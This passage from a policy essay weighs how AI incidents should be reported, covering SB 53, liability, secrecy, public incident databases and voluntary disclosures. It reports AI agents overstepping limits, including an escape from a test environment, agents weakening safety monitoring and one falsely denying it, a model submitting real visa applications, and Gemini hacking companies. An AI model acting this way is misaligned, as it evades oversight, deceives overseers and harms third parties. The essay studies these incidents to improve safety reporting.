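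Some companies that would have to comply also want stricter rules. OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 after the attack, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, thinks the governor should have signed an earlier, broader bill instead of vetoing it.

### Burden, liability and secrecy

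Near misses could produce a large number of reports. Suppose a company's agents carry out a million tasks a day and, in one task out of 100,000, overstep a limit in a way that could have led to harm. The company would then have ten near misses to report each day, or 3,650 a year. Nuclear plant operators had trouble picking out the important reports among a similar number.

Arnold and Llerena would limit the work of reporting by matching the detail to the event. Most incidents would need only a short notice, perhaps grouped with others in a periodic report, and officials could ask for more if they saw a reason. This seems workable for the companies, which already have the logs, but harder for whoever reads the reports, because they have to recognise an important one among thousands of dull ones. An office that made its first full-time hire in September 2026 would struggle with 3,650 reports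 a year, so the companies may have to do the first sorting, under rules about what they can't leave out.

Liability is a more serious objection. Hoefer observes that a frank account of what failed, and what engineers knew at the time, is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as it is to other engineers. The Commission says that reporting a serious incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing, but a court could still read the report. A safe harbour that protected the company from all claims would go too far, because its victims would lose their remedy. A pilot who reports a mistake has usually made a slip, while a company may have chosen to save money on safeguards.

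Under American aviation law, courts can't admit the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about the cause of an accident as evidence in a civil suit for damages, but both sides can still use the underlying facts. AI developers could report their own analysis of a failure under the same protection and still be held liable for the failure.

A detailed report could help attackers or show competitors how a company's model works. That is a good reason to withhold the exact steps of an attack until the flaw is fixed, but a weaker one for keeping the whole report in one office. Arnold and Llerena note that some state laws restrict what officials can share from companies' assessments of internal use, even with the federal government, which is better placed to act on threats to national security. They also observe that employees of OpenAI's competitors were among those asking the most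 useful questions about the Hugging Face attack, and could do so only because OpenAI had published something about it.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that SB 53 is supposed to produce evidence for later policy to build on, but says California still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents. An incident report must include only four items, and no breakout has clearly met the reporting threshold, so the first yearly report could be nearly empty.

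### What the public collections can add to a hazard log

Because official reports are not public, outsiders mostly use public collections. The AI Incident Database, set up by the Partnership on AI, holds thousands of reports, mostly press coverage of harm from systems already in use, and has little on near misses. The OECD runs a monitor that automatically searches the news for incidents. The Agent Incident Registry of 2026 covers only AI agents, but it isn't limited to news of actual harm.

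A news story can reveal a hazard but seldom the failure mode behind it. Suppose a newspaper reports that warehouse robots blocked workers during a fire alarm. A rival robot maker can add "robot blocks an escape route" to its hazard log, but its engineers need to know why the robots were in the way before they can choose a control. If the software slowed the robots because people were near, the slowing rule needs to change. If the alarm cut power to the wireless network and the robots stopped where they stood, they need a backup connection. If a supervisor pressed pause, supervisors need different instructions. The workers who spoke to the reporter wouldn't know which of these happened.

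The people who know what happened in an AI incident rarely add to the record. Researchers who studied the AI Incident Database in 2025 found that only 5.8 per cent of new entries had a response from the parties involved.

For AI agents, the missing details are similar to those Arnold and Llerena ask for about the Hugging Face incident, in questions partly taken from the researcher Stephen Casper. They ask how hard it was to escape from the test environment, what instructions and incentives the agents had, which safeguards OpenAI had switched off, how OpenAI noticed the incident, and whether anything similar had happened before. An engineer at another company would need most of the answers to judge whether its own tests had the same weakness. A journalist can't get them without the developer's help, and SB 53's reporting form doesn't include these questions.

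The collections are still useful for finding whole categories that a team has left out, such as agent failures that involve no attacker.

### What companies publish voluntarily

The most detailed accounts so far have come from the developers. In September 2026 OpenAI announced an internal framework for reporting misbehaviour faster. By 16 October it had published 19 cases, according to Fortune, most of them from May or June. On 20 October it described two more, in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied it. OpenAI told ABC News that it had no satisfying explanation, but other developers can still act on the account by checking whether their own agents can change their monitoring.

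In October, Anthropic published an account of unintended actions. In one case, it had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The practice page failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. Hoefer reports that the department processed none of them. An engineer could have learned the hazard, that a test agent acts on a live system, from a news report of the applications. Anthropic's account also shows how it happened, which was that the practice version was unavailable and the model could find the real one by searching.

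Each company decides what to disclose and when. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and Google told the public nearly two months later, when the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it. Companies that volunteer information also attract more scrutiny than those that keep quiet, so the number of published cases is a poor measure of whose agents behave worst.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are among the developers that have also agreed to share information privately with each other about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, through an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues that the right people should get timely, usable information. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government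 Notifications* (2025), it is unclear how members have put the agreement into practice. It also isn't obvious that an agent filing visa applications would count as a vulnerability, a threat or a capability.

One review suggests that unpublished material can change how outsiders judge a developer's safeguards. In October 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough. But Anthropic had shown METR examples that it left out of the public version, and these led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic deserves some credit for showing them to an outsider. Any other developers that use similar monitoring can learn only from the public version, which makes the monitoring look stronger.
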